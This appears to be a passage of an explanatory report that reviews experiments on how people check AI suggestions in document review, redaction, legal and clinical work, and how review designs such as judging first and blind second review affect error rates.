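Beck and colleagues ran an experiment on errors of commission. They recruited 2,784 people through an online platform for paid studies and showed each of them ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen gave a value for a particular year and type of emission, "according to the AI", and asked whether it was correct. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, without a working AI, and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with such tables.

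Participants were scored on only the last seven tables, where three suggestions were correct and four were wrong. Accepting every suggestion would have scored 43%, and rejecting every one would have scored 57%. Participants averaged between 66% and 68%.

Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they called a suggestion wrong. They made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions than the others, which the abstract presents as one of the two main findings. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their accuracy was slightly higher in the raw figures (68% against 66%) and no different after the researchers controlled for other factors. The extra work made people accept more suggestions, both correct and wrong.

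Review software can make either redacting or releasing a passage take more effort. A person who redacts by hand has to find the passage, mark it and pick an exemption, while leaving it alone takes no effort. When a tool has already marked the passage and filled in the exemption, keeping the redaction takes one click or none, and removing it may require an explanation. If the emissions result carries over, this design would lead to more wrongful withholding, because it removes the extra work of redacting, which used to favour the requester.

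Participants' attitudes towards AI predicted their performance better than the other characteristics the researchers measured, such as age and sex. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical ones caught more of the wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. This is a correlation, because people cannot be randomly assigned to be sceptical, and sceptics may also differ in ways the survey did not measure. The 1,554 participants who had not taken the survey performed much like its more enthusiastic respondents.

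A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of participants, on top of a fee of £1.95, made no meaningful difference. The bonus may have been too small, or participants may already have been doing their best. It also made little difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect, which counts against the idea that a few early mistakes make people more vigilant, at least over ten tables.

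Detection depended most on the kind of error. Participants caught 82% of misspelled values, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. In records review, a wrong digit is similar to a misread phone number, and a rule error is similar to a wrong judgement about privilege. Non-experts would probably miss most wrong judgements about privilege.

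Participants spent about as long on wrong suggestions (54 seconds) as on correct ones (55 seconds), so a manager could not find the errors from time per page alone.

Beck and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment has a serious gap because no group did the task without suggestions. Some people who accepted a value that broke the rules would surely have picked it on their own, so the study can't show how much error the suggestions caused. The participants were also not experts, and the task was too short to show fatigue. For public records, a more important limit is that every screen pointed to the value that needed checking. A records reviewer gets no such help with an address that the software missed, so the experiment doesn't show how often people catch omissions.

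### Officials and algorithmic advice

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied whether people making public-sector decisions defer more to a machine than to a person. In their first experiment, participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. They found no evidence of automation bias, which here would mean following the algorithm more often than the expert. A second experiment gave the same result.

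The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow the advice when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. The researchers then repeated the design with Dutch civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They suggest that a recent scandal over discrimination in the Dutch childcare benefits system, which involved an algorithm, had made officials more alert to the danger.

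These null results are useful, but they cover less than a records office needs to know. They compare one source of advice with another, so the experiment would have found no automation bias in this sense even if people had over-relied on both equally. A reviewer who approves a wrong redaction because the tool proposed it might have approved it just as readily from a colleague. That is mildly reassuring about AI, but it is worrying for second reviews, in which a senior reviewer sees the first reviewer's marks.

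Selective adherence is a more specific risk. McDonald and his colleagues feared that a classifier could learn to recommend closing files about a particular ethnic group. If reviewers accepted those recommendations more readily than others, human checking would be weakest where the classifier was most unfair. The civil servants' results give some hope, but they took part just after a national scandal, and few records offices can count on that much attention.

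Working reviewers do not always defer to AI. In one check, State Department staff rejected 42% of the model's decisions to keep cables classified.

### Evidence across many experiments

A single experiment covers one task, so averages across many experiments are useful. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. They expressed results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores.

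People working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). This loss was slightly larger in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as a reviewer does when she accepts or rejects a redaction.

The average combines two opposite results. When the AI alone was better than the people, the pair did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54), but when the people were better, the pair outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with another team's experiments, in which the AI was 73% accurate on two different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to leave the decisions to the AI. They identified birds with 81% accuracy on their own and 90% with the AI. The proposed explanation is that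 people who are good at a task also know when the AI is wrong.

If that is right, human checking should help most on questions that reviewers understand better than the software, such as whether releasing an official's advice would cause foreseeable harm, and least on tedious searches for numbers and names, where a reviewer may reject correct flags. The comparison with AI alone matters less in offices where law or policy requires a person to decide, because they can't choose AI alone. Even there, it shows how much of the AI's advantage is lost when a person checks its work.

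*Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers in that analysis and found that most gave participants no feedback on whether their answers were right. There was tentative evidence of better results in the studies that did. AI explanations were associated with gains when participants also got feedback, and with losses when they did not.

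The lack of feedback makes those studies a fairly good match for records review. Staff sometimes learn from an appeal that they withheld too much, but they rarely hear about an address they failed to redact, because the person it belongs to may never find out.

Two years later, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies never measured the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. The papers also measure very different outcomes, including speed and creative quality, so neither figure predicts the size of the effect in a FOIA office.

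AI agents did nearly all of the work for Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, from finding papers to extracting the numbers, and people checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second AI system, from a different developer, checked the extracted figures in another 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. By the rule of three, up to about 10% of the papers could still contain such an error. Vaccaro and colleagues call their checks a sanity check and ask for larger independent audits.

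### How a better model can weaken the check

The catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects, may fall as the AI improves. A better model leaves fewer errors, and people miss rare things more often. If the model in the example found 95% of the sensitive records with the same number of flags, only one unflagged record in 950 would be sensitive, compared with one in about 240 before.

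The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. Suppose an older model makes 60 slips and 40 errors of judgement, and reviewers catch them at the rates in the emissions experiment, 82% and 31%. They catch about 62% of the errors overall. If a newer model makes 10 slips and 30 errors of judgement, reviewers who work exactly as before catch only about 44%. The number of errors they miss nevertheless falls from about 38 to about 22.

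Reviewers who see the model get things right week after week may read less closely. This is partly justified trust and partly automation bias, and an outside observer cannot tell the two apart.

| | Model recall 80%, reviewer finds 25% of the rest | Model recall 95%, reviewer finds 10% of the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unflagged records both miss | 300 | 90 |
| Correct flags dismissed | 80 | 95 |
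| Wrongful releases | 380 | 185 |

In this comparison, the reviewer's catch rate for unflagged sensitive records falls by more than half with the better model, but wrongful releases also fall by half. An agency that judged its process by the catch rate alone would conclude that the better model had made things worse. A catch rate can be high because the software makes many obvious mistakes.

A modest improvement in the model can increase wrongful releases if reviewers stop checking the records it doesn't flag. Suppose recall rose from 80% to 85%, but reviewers no longer caught any of the 300 records the model missed and dismissed 85 correct flags. There would be 385 wrongful releases, five more than before the upgrade.

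With the 95% model, more than half of the wrongful releases come from flags the reviewer dismissed. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that people lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms people overall. An office with a very good model therefore has to worry about staff overruling it too easily as well as trusting it too much.

The remaining errors may also be of a worse kind. Beck and colleagues cite research on text annotation in which people working alone made fairly random mistakes, while people correcting a machine's labels made more systematic ones. A tired reviewer might miss one inspector's address in one file, but if a model can't read a certain scanned form, reviewers who rely on its highlights will miss the address of everyone who filled it in. Comparing two reviewers' decisions would not reveal the problem if both had relied on the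 same highlights, because they would have missed the same addresses.

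## Experiments with reviewers of sensitive and legal documents

Realistic values for the combined miss rate have to come from experiments. In the most comparable ones, people reviewed government, court or medical documents with and without AI. Most report only how well people did with the AI overall. One, at Sandia National Laboratories, separately reports how well they did when the AI was wrong, and the published figures for some of the others allow a rough estimate of this.

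### Government documents in Glasgow

In 2019, McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis published the first results of a University of Glasgow experiment in *How Sensitivity Classification Effectiveness Impacts Reviewers in Technology-Assisted Sensitivity Review*. They published a much longer analysis of the experiment in 2020, in *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*.

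The eight participants all had a background in politics or international relations and knew freedom-of-information law, but none was a professional reviewer. After an hour of training and eight practice documents, each of them read 60 real internal documents from the British government. They looked for material covered by the exemptions for international relations and personal information in the UK's Freedom of Information Act. The documents came from a collection of 4,000 that 24 expert reviewers from government departments had already judged. One expert's decision on each document was the reference standard.

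The documents came in three batches of 20, each with 5 sensitive and 15 harmless documents. One batch had no predictions. Another had middling predictions, which flagged 3 of the 5 sensitive documents and wrongly flagged 3 of the 15 harmless ones. In the last batch, the predictions always matched the expert's judgments. The researchers wrote the predictions themselves instead of using a real classifier. They chose believable errors and made the middling predictions about as accurate as classifiers they had published in 2014 and 2017. Those classifiers had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of sensitive documents and the share of harmless documents that are classified correctly.

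| | No predictions | Middling predictions | Perfect predictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive documents found | 13 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
| Harmless documents passed | 82 of 120 | 96 of 120 | 93 of 120 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Words per minute | 151 | 260 | 244 |

Without predictions, the participants did no better than chance, marking a third of the sensitive documents and a third of the harmless ones as sensitive. But they agreed with one another about as much as government experts had in an earlier test (a kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.44 for the experts). They may have shared an idea of what counts as sensitive that differed from the experts'.

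The middling predictions raised the reviewers' balanced accuracy by 38%, to 0.69, which the researchers present as strong evidence for the technology. But the simulated classifier scored almost exactly the same by itself. An office could have sorted the documents just as well without reviewers, although someone would still have had to find the sensitive passages. With perfect predictions, the reviewers did worse than the software because they overruled correct predictions.

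### What the Glasgow reviewers did with wrong predictions

The researchers published each reviewer's hit rate, but not the reviewers' accuracy on the documents that the software got wrong. In the middling batch, the software missed two of the five sensitive documents, so the eight reviewers had 16 chances to catch a miss. Two reviewers found four of the five, so each must have caught at least one miss. The catch rate was therefore at least 2 out of 16, but it could have been far higher, because a hit rate doesn't show which documents a reviewer found.

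In the batch with perfect predictions, the reviewers rejected 6 of 40 correct flags, or 15%. If they rejected correct flags equally often in the middling batch, they caught only two or three of the 16 misses there, about half the rate at which they found sensitive documents without any software. Automation bias could explain this, but so could the missed documents being harder than the rest, which is likely because the researchers had picked documents that a classifier might miss.

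The same method gives a much better result for false flags. With perfect predictions, the reviewers marked 27 of 120 harmless documents as sensitive although the software had cleared them. If they did this equally often in the middling batch, they approved only two or three of the software's 24 false flags. Both estimates are very rough because they assume that the reviewers behaved the same way with two different sets of documents.

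The design of the review screen is one reason to expect this pattern. Reviewers had to highlight the sensitive text to agree that a document was sensitive, so a false flag led them to search for text that wasn't there. They only had to write a short comment to agree that a document was harmless.

Reading speeds fit the same explanation. Without predictions, reviewers read the documents they judged harmless at 224 words a minute. With predictions, they read fastest, at 288, when they agreed with the software that a document was harmless, and slowed to 188 when they judged a document harmless that the software had flagged. With only eight reviewers, neither change from the unaided speed was statistically significant, although reviewers were significantly faster overall when they agreed with the software than when they disagreed. Reading faster is sensible if the software is right, but reviewers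 will also read quickly through the documents it wrongly clears unless something makes them stop.

Each prediction came with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Reviewers tended to agree with the software more when the score was high. Six of the eight reviewers had a kappa above 0.5 with its high-confidence predictions, compared with two for its low-confidence ones. The differences between individual confidence levels were not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers had assigned the scores at random and then checked that they looked credible, so a high score did not mean a prediction was more likely to be right. The experiment shows how people might react to a score, but not whether an accurate score would help them.

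### How far the Glasgow results go

The gains from predictions may partly reflect differences between the documents in each batch. The reported average document length differs between batches (427 words without predictions, 517 with middling ones and 515 with perfect ones), so it appears that all reviewers read the same 20 documents without help. If those documents were harder, the gain from the predictions is smaller than it looks. The longer documents in the other batches would also raise the number of words reviewed per minute, because reviewers had to write a comment on each document whatever its length. The team varied the order of the batches, which guards against practice effects but not against differences between the documents.

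The 2020 paper also used stricter statistical tests than the 2019 one. Under these tests, the gain in balanced accuracy from middling predictions remained significant, but the gain in F2, the recall-weighted score, did not.

McDonald and colleagues suggest that governments could hire less experienced reviewers, give them predictions like these, and reserve experts for high-risk documents. The speed results support this, but the accuracy results count against it. Reviewers with the middling software still missed 17 of 40 sensitive documents, which is a big improvement on 27 but too many for any department to publish the documents they cleared. A department would also need to identify the high-risk documents before anyone had reviewed them.

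### Classified text at Sandia

Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, tested staff whose jobs include deciding whether documents contain classified information (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023, *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*). They are trained to do this by comparing each document with a written guide.

In the first experiment, 14 participants each read 24 excerpts of about ten lines from documents on one weapon system. Sixteen excerpts were classified and eight were not. Half of the excerpts came with a correct suggestion, a quarter with a wrong one that the researchers had made up, and a quarter with none. The suggestions imitated two kinds of software, both older in design than today's language models. One was a machine-learning model that scored a text by key terms it had learned from classified and unclassified documents.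 The other was a rule-based program built from the classification guide.

Compared with having no suggestion, participants were better at telling classified from unclassified text when the suggestion was correct and worse when it was wrong. The differences among all three conditions were statistically significant. The worst result, 25% lower accuracy than without a suggestion, came when the machine-learning aid called a classified excerpt unclassified while showing its score and highlighting terms. Sandia withheld the underlying accuracy for security reasons, so readers can't tell how many more classified excerpts participants missed. If reviewers normally recognised 80% of classified excerpts, they would have recognised 60% in this case.

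When the rule-based program wrongly called a classified excerpt unclassified, it showed no rules or highlights, and accuracy did not fall significantly. Stites and colleagues conclude that people were more likely to follow a wrong suggestion when it came with more information. That is plausible, but the two cases involved different aids as well as different amounts of information. The wrong machine-learning suggestions also kept the same highlighted terms as the correct ones. Reviewers may have inferred that there was a sound basis for calling the text unclassified despite those terms, a reassurance they did not have when the rule-based program highlighted nothing.

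The 25% figure is also based on only about 28 judgements, since the design implies that each participant saw two such excerpts. The researchers compared six kinds of suggestion with the baseline, and the reported test corresponds to a p-value of about 0.02, which would not be significant after a strict correction for six comparisons. The result is a good reason to test explanations before giving them to reviewers, but it does not reliably show how much harm they do.

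When the aid wrongly called an unclassified excerpt classified, however, participants who overruled it took longer than they would have without a suggestion. Stites and colleagues think these participants were reading closely to make sure there was nothing to protect, much like the Glasgow reviewers who slowed down when they rejected a flag.

### Full documents at Sandia

The second Sandia experiment was more realistic but smaller. Seven participants each reviewed as many as they could of 16 complete documents, which ran from 1 to 113 pages, and finished between 5 and 14. They had an interactive version of the classification guide on screen, linked to the passages that had triggered each rule. Suggestions came only from the rule-based program, and they were its real output, including its mistakes.

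Correct suggestions on classified documents doubled participants' accuracy (95% confidence interval: 43% to 157% above the baseline) and cut the time by 42%. Accuracy meant getting both the classification level and the category right. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the doubling suggests that people working alone got no more than about half of the documents completely right. Some of their errors would have been wrong labels on documents they still kept secret.

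With wrong suggestions, accuracy was 14% above the baseline, with an interval from 85% below to 113% above. Stites and colleagues rightly treat this as no meaningful difference, but the interval includes a large loss of accuracy, so the result doesn't show that wrong suggestions are harmless. They did not run significance tests because the study had so few participants. Wrong and correct suggestions also appeared on different documents, so differences in difficulty may have affected the result.

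Participants in this small group were generally more confident about the classified documents they got right than about those they got wrong. But when a suggestion of "unclassified" was wrong, they were more confident if they followed it than if they rejected it. Confidence was therefore a poor guide to which of these decisions needed a second look, which is worrying for any office that relies on reviewers to ask for help when unsure.

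Stites and colleagues stress that neither task matches the real job. Working reviewers can look things up and consult colleagues, and over time they would learn where a tool is unreliable, whereas the participants had never used these tools.

### Debt cases reviewed by law students

In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues tested an assistant that uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1. This large language model dates from 2025, so it is much newer than the Glasgow and Sandia tools but not the latest.

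A court can issue a default judgment against someone who doesn't respond to a lawsuit. In California, a company that buys old debts and sues to collect them must first meet legal requirements, such as providing evidence of the date of the last payment. Court staff have only a few minutes to check each case. Researchers examined 100 cases in which a California court had granted default judgment and found that four should never have succeeded. In another four the amount was too high, and 37 had errors that needed correcting before judgment.

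Their assistant reads the case file, which averages 55 pages, and reports whether each of seven requirements is met. It supports each answer with quotations that software has confirmed appear in the file. The reviewer can click through to the page.

Sixty-six law students received 80 minutes of training, then reviewed cases with or without the assistant. They had ten minutes for each case. The reference standard was the majority view of three other law students who had annotated each case beforehand without the assistant. Agreement among those annotators ranged from moderate to almost perfect, depending on the requirement.

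With the assistant, students were 5.6% more accurate (4.9 percentage points) and 25.9% faster, taking about 36 seconds per requirement compared with 49 for students without it. Both differences were highly significant. The analysis uses 217 case reviews from each group. The paper says that each student reviewed 12 cases, which would have produced more reviews, but does not explain the discrepancy.

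The published rates make it possible to work back to approximate counts of each kind of error.

| | Students alone | Students with assistant | Assistant alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defects missed, out of 105 | 24 | 18 | Not published |
| Valid requirements rejected, out of 1,414 | 154 | 85 | Not published |
| All errors, out of 1,519 | 178 | 103 | 114 |
| Accuracy | 88.3% | 93.2% | 92.5% |

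Students with the assistant made 75 fewer errors, and 69 of the errors avoided were false alarms, in which a student rejected a valid requirement. In records review, the equivalent would be a tool that greatly reduces wrongful withholding and slightly reduces wrongful release. A court worried about unjust judgments would benefit more from a tool that mainly reduces missed defects, though an unaided clerk with four minutes may behave very differently from an unaided student with ten. In a separate sample of 100 requests, the court had rejected none on these requirements, although six had major defects.

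### The debt assistant's own mistakes

Worledge and colleagues do not report how students did on the requirements that the assistant got wrong, but comparing the students' errors with the assistant's gives a lower limit on how many of its errors they corrected. On four of the seven requirements, students with the assistant made fewer errors than the assistant did by itself, about 16 fewer in total. They must therefore have corrected at least about 16 of its 114 errors, or one in seven. They may have corrected many more and added new ones of their own.

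One requirement was that the judgment requested match the original complaint, for example in the amount claimed. The assistant alone assessed this correctly 93% of the time, while students were right 90% of the time with or without it. With the assistant, students caught 18 of 19 defects, compared with 11 without it, but they also wrongly rejected about 20 valid requests, compared with 14.

For two other requirements, students with the assistant missed slightly more defects. They caught 16 of 24 problems with the debtor's address, compared with 18 for those working alone, and 13 of 17 problems with the balance owed, compared with 14. This would be consistent with the assistant wrongly approving a few cases and students following it, but the researchers note that the differences are small enough to be chance.

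Students using the assistant did at least as well as both unaided students and the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. That is unusual, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with an AI better than themselves generally do worse than the AI alone. Worledge and colleagues think that students and the assistant made different mistakes and corrected each other's. The quotations probably helped too, because a student can check a quoted date in seconds instead of spending minutes finding it in 55 pages. However, students using the assistant beat the assistant alone by less than one percentage point overall, so relying on that margin would be unwise.

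The experiment was also easier for reviewers than court work would be. Students had an explicit checklist, which court staff do not routinely use, and they used the tool for only one four-hour session. When the ten minutes ran out, the system marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, so some missed defects may be due to slow work rather than bad judgement. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court before permanent use, partly to see whether staff come to rely too much on the assistant.

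### Highlighting in legal complaints

Software that marks passages for exemption review works mostly by highlighting, which one large experiment tested in legal documents. For *Building a Better Lawyer*, published by Harvard Law School, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) recruited 206 students from nine US law schools. Each student read three legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and answered questions about them. They had no AI help, a one-sentence summary, highlighted text, or both the summary and highlighting.

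The data come from early 2022, before ChatGPT appeared. The tool belonged to Thomson Reuters, a legal publisher, and its editors used it to write summaries. The highlighting was a by-product, with darker shading on the words that most influenced the summary.

Students with highlighting alone finished in under 16 minutes on average, compared with more than 22 minutes for those without any AI, a 30% reduction. The summary alone made no difference. Students with both highlighting and the summary were slower than those with only highlighting. Average accuracy was between 85% and 88% in all four groups.

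The experiment did not test how people respond to AI mistakes. The researchers started with 100 complaints, kept the 58 whose summaries two lawyers had both rated ready for publication, and used three of those in the experiment. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call errors an important subject for later work.

The experiment does offer some evidence on omissions. If highlighting makes readers neglect the rest of the page, students who had it should have done worse on questions whose answers were not highlighted. But the pattern of answers did not differ significantly between the groups on any question. In a parallel study with the same participants, highlighting did not change the share of time they spent on each part of a complaint.

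That is encouraging, but there are two reasons not to apply it directly to redaction. The students had the questions in front of them and kept looking until they found the answer. A typical question was which state a company had an address for service in. Someone checking a file for anything sensitive has no such list and can't tell when she has found everything. The groups were also fairly small, with about 50 students in each, and the test for equal accuracy could rule out a difference of around seven percentage points but not a smaller one. A three-point drop in recall would matter in an office that reads thousands of sensitive pages.

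### Marking personal details in clinical notes

The closest medical equivalent of redaction is removing names, addresses and other personal details from clinical notes so that researchers can use them. A program can mark the likely details, and a person can then correct its marks. Reviewers look for the same kinds of detail as a FOIA officer protecting personal privacy, and there is usually little dispute about which details to remove.

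*The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* describes how two people marked personal details in 2,100 pathology reports under three arrangements. In one, a program called PhysioNet DeID marked the reports first, which made the work faster with little difference in quality. The researchers warn against generalising, because they had adapted the program to Australian details beforehand and a worse tool could lower quality. They also say the time spent adapting the tool should count against the time it saves.

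*Web-Based Application Based on Human-in-the-Loop Deep Learning for Deidentifying Free-Text Data* reports results for a newer kind of tool, a model trained specifically to recognise personal details. People missed 2.4% of the details without the model's marks and 1.1% with them. Most of the gain came from names, where the share missed fell from 3.3% to 1.5%. Precision fell slightly, from 99.85% to 99.58%.

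Those totals do not separate details the model marked from those it missed. The small categories give mixed hints about whether people caught what the model missed. People found every phone number without the model but 96.7% with it, a difference that could be a single number out of 30. They found every address either way, even though a model from the same project had found only three of six addresses in a separate test. If the model that did the marking was equally poor at addresses, people must have found some that it missed. There are too few examples to conclude much more.

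*Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* describes a related use of language models. Researchers used MedGemma, a medical model from Google, and Meta's Llama to extract facts from patients' records, which people then checked. This was faster than reading the records by hand and at least as accurate. The improvement was clearest for details that are easy to overlook, such as a family history of cancer. The researchers suggest that a person searching many notes under time pressure may stop at the first plausible answer or miss mentions entirely. This plausibly explains why the software helps when it is right, but it also suggests a danger when it is wrong, because a checker who sees a plausible answer on the screen could accept it without searching the notes.

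That study did not involve removing personal details, so its result may not carry over. Family history was a required database field, so an omission showed up as a blank, whereas an address that a reviewer misses leaves no blank in the released record.

### Where the experiments agree and conflict

| Experiment | AI | Overall effect | When the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Glasgow, 2019–2020 | Simulated classifier like those of 2014–2017 | Balanced accuracy up from 0.50 to 0.69, speed up 72% | Caught at least 2 of 16 missed sensitive documents |
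| Sandia excerpts, 2023 | Key-term model and rule-based program | Better with correct suggestions | 25% less accurate in the worst case |
| Sandia full documents, 2023 | Rule-based program | Accuracy doubled with correct suggestions | No clear change |
| Stanford, 2026 | GPT-4.1 with quotations | Accuracy up from 88% to 93%, 26% less time | Corrected at least 16 of 114 errors |
| Harvard, data from 2022 | Summaries and highlighting | 30% less time with highlighting alone, same accuracy | Not tested |
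| Clinical notes | Trained model for personal details | Share missed down from 2.4% to 1.1% | Not reported |

Every experiment that compared overall accuracy found that people with AI did at least as well as people without it. This is strong evidence that suggestions don't make reviewers worse in general, but much weaker evidence about any particular tool, because the average depends on how often the suggestions are right. A third of the suggestions were wrong in Sandia's first experiment, whereas GPT-4.1 was wrong on about 7.5% of the requirements in the Stanford trial. A tool that is often wrong gives people more chances to be misled but also more reason to distrust it, so the results of one experiment can't simply be scaled to the other.

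The experiments' findings seem to conflict most on explanations. Sandia's participants did worst when a wrong suggestion came with highlighted terms and a score, but Stanford's students did well with an assistant that explained every answer. Much of this difference may come from what the explanations contained. A quotation from a bank statement lets a reviewer check whether the date of last payment is there. A list of terms with a score shows which terms influenced the software's conclusion, but not whether the conclusion is right. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research that draws the same distinction and finds that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer.

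Quotations are a limited remedy for records review, however, because they can show that something is present, such as a phone number on page 12, but not that a 40-page file contains nothing sensitive. The files that the software wrongly clears are the ones that lead to wrongful release. In Sandia's first experiment, the most harmful suggestion was that an excerpt contained nothing classified.

The time saved also varied. Glasgow's reviewers read 72% faster, needing about 42% less time per word. Harvard's and Stanford's students saved between a quarter and a third of their time, and Sandia's reviewers saved none on short excerpts but 42% on full documents with correct suggestions. The savings seem largest where there is a lot to read and the answer is in one place. This suggests that an agency would save more time on long case files than on short emails if it lets reviewers skip what the software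 doesn't mark. Most of the saving should disappear if they still have to read every line.

The document experiments that asked people to find problems all used material with far more problems than ordinary records have. A quarter of Glasgow's documents were sensitive, two thirds of Sandia's excerpts were classified, and about 7% of Stanford's requirements had a defect, compared with 2% of records in the invented collection. Because people miss rare things more often, reviewers would probably miss errors more often in a routine collection than they did in these experiments. The experiments were also too short for anyone to learn a tool's weaknesses or stop paying attention, even in Glasgow, where participants spent 15 to 19 hours on the task, including training.

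The most direct evidence on wrong suggestions comes from the oldest kinds of software. Sandia's key-term model could mislead people by highlighting words under a wrong label, but a language model can write a fluent legal argument for its mistake, as GPT-3.5 did with the memo about uranium miners. Of these experiments, only the Stanford trial and the study of bowel-disease records used large language models, and neither reported separate results for the cases the model got wrong. The Stanford team could probably produce them from decisions it has already collected.

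## Review designs meant to catch more errors

An agency that has bought a review tool needs to arrange the work so that people catch more of the tool's mistakes. Researchers have tested few ways of doing this with people who review government records. The Glasgow and Sandia experiments tested predictions and explanations. *SARA* (2024) describes other research on grouping similar documents or choosing which ones people should label first, all of it using 3,801 real government documents. Larooij and Graus report that combining the two made reviewers more efficient, but this does not necessarily mean that reviewers caught more errors. The evidence for most other designs comes from medicine, airport security and online experiments.

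### Judging before seeing the suggestion

A reviewer who decides before the AI's suggestion appears can't be anchored by it. Deciding first is an example of what psychologists call a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick, habitual judgement and makes a person think. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose.

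The best-known test with AI is *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021). The study showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI picked out the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, which they could then revise, after waiting 30 seconds, or after clicking a button.

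| Participants who picked out the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Meals the AI got right (estimated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

The last row is calculated from the other two. When the AI was wrong, people followed its suggestion in 64% of answers if they saw it immediately, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. Forcing therefore undid a little under half of the harm from wrong suggestions, but people would still have done better on those meals with no AI.

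Forcing seems to have lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. That difference is small enough to be chance, but *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also interprets the experiment as showing less reliance on correct predictions. If the drop is real, the value of forcing depends on how often the tool is wrong. If one suggestion in four is wrong, the gains and losses roughly cancel out. If one in twenty is wrong, overall accuracy would fall by about four points, although an agency might accept that if the errors forcing caught were much more harmful than the ones it added.

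The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that judging first is better than a 30-second delay. People also liked the more effective designs less. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more than others when they had to choose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement, but the benefit was nearly equal for everyone when only the ingredient to remove counted.

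Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, 2022) reports that radiologists who had to record a provisional decision before seeing the AI's findings took no longer than others but rated its advice less useful.

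The time result probably won't carry over to records review. A radiologist has to look at the whole image with or without AI, but highlights in a 40-page file save time by showing the reviewer where to look. If she has to mark up all 40 pages before any highlights appear, the agency loses most of that saving. The agency could instead use the design on a random tenth of files, which would also show how much its reviewers find without help. Nobody appears to have tested this on records reviewers.

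### Blind second review

A second reviewer is useful only if she doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, and she is more likely to repeat them if she can see the first one's decisions. The largest study of this, *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021), covered about 1.1 million women screened for breast cancer in England, where two specialists read each woman's X-rays. It compared centres that hide the first decision from the second reader with centres that don't.

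Among women attending for the first time, when the first reader called a woman back for more tests, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the decision was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader passed the X-rays, the second reader called back 2.3% of women whether or not the decision was visible. If records reviewers behave similarly, hiding the first decision would mainly reduce wrongful withholding, because a colleague's redaction would influence the second reviewer less. It would do much less to catch sensitive material that the first reviewer had cleared for release.

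Hiding the first reader's decision from the second led to more disagreements, which go to further readers for a ruling, but to no clear increase in cancers found. The centres also differed in other ways, since first readers, whom the blinding could not have influenced, called back fewer women where the second reader worked blind (5.09% against 5.35%). But call-backs were still lower with blind reading in six centres that used both practices. In a Dutch programme that didn't send disagreements for a ruling, blind double reading found 83% of cancers, compared with 76% when the first decision was visible, but it led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

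*The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, the pathology-report study described earlier, compares the time taken by two review methods on a task closer to redaction. Each method used two people and 700 reports. The work took 37.4 hours in total when the second person checked the first one's marks, and 55.2 hours when both marked the reports separately and then settled their differences. The researchers found that checking gave better quality and recommend it.

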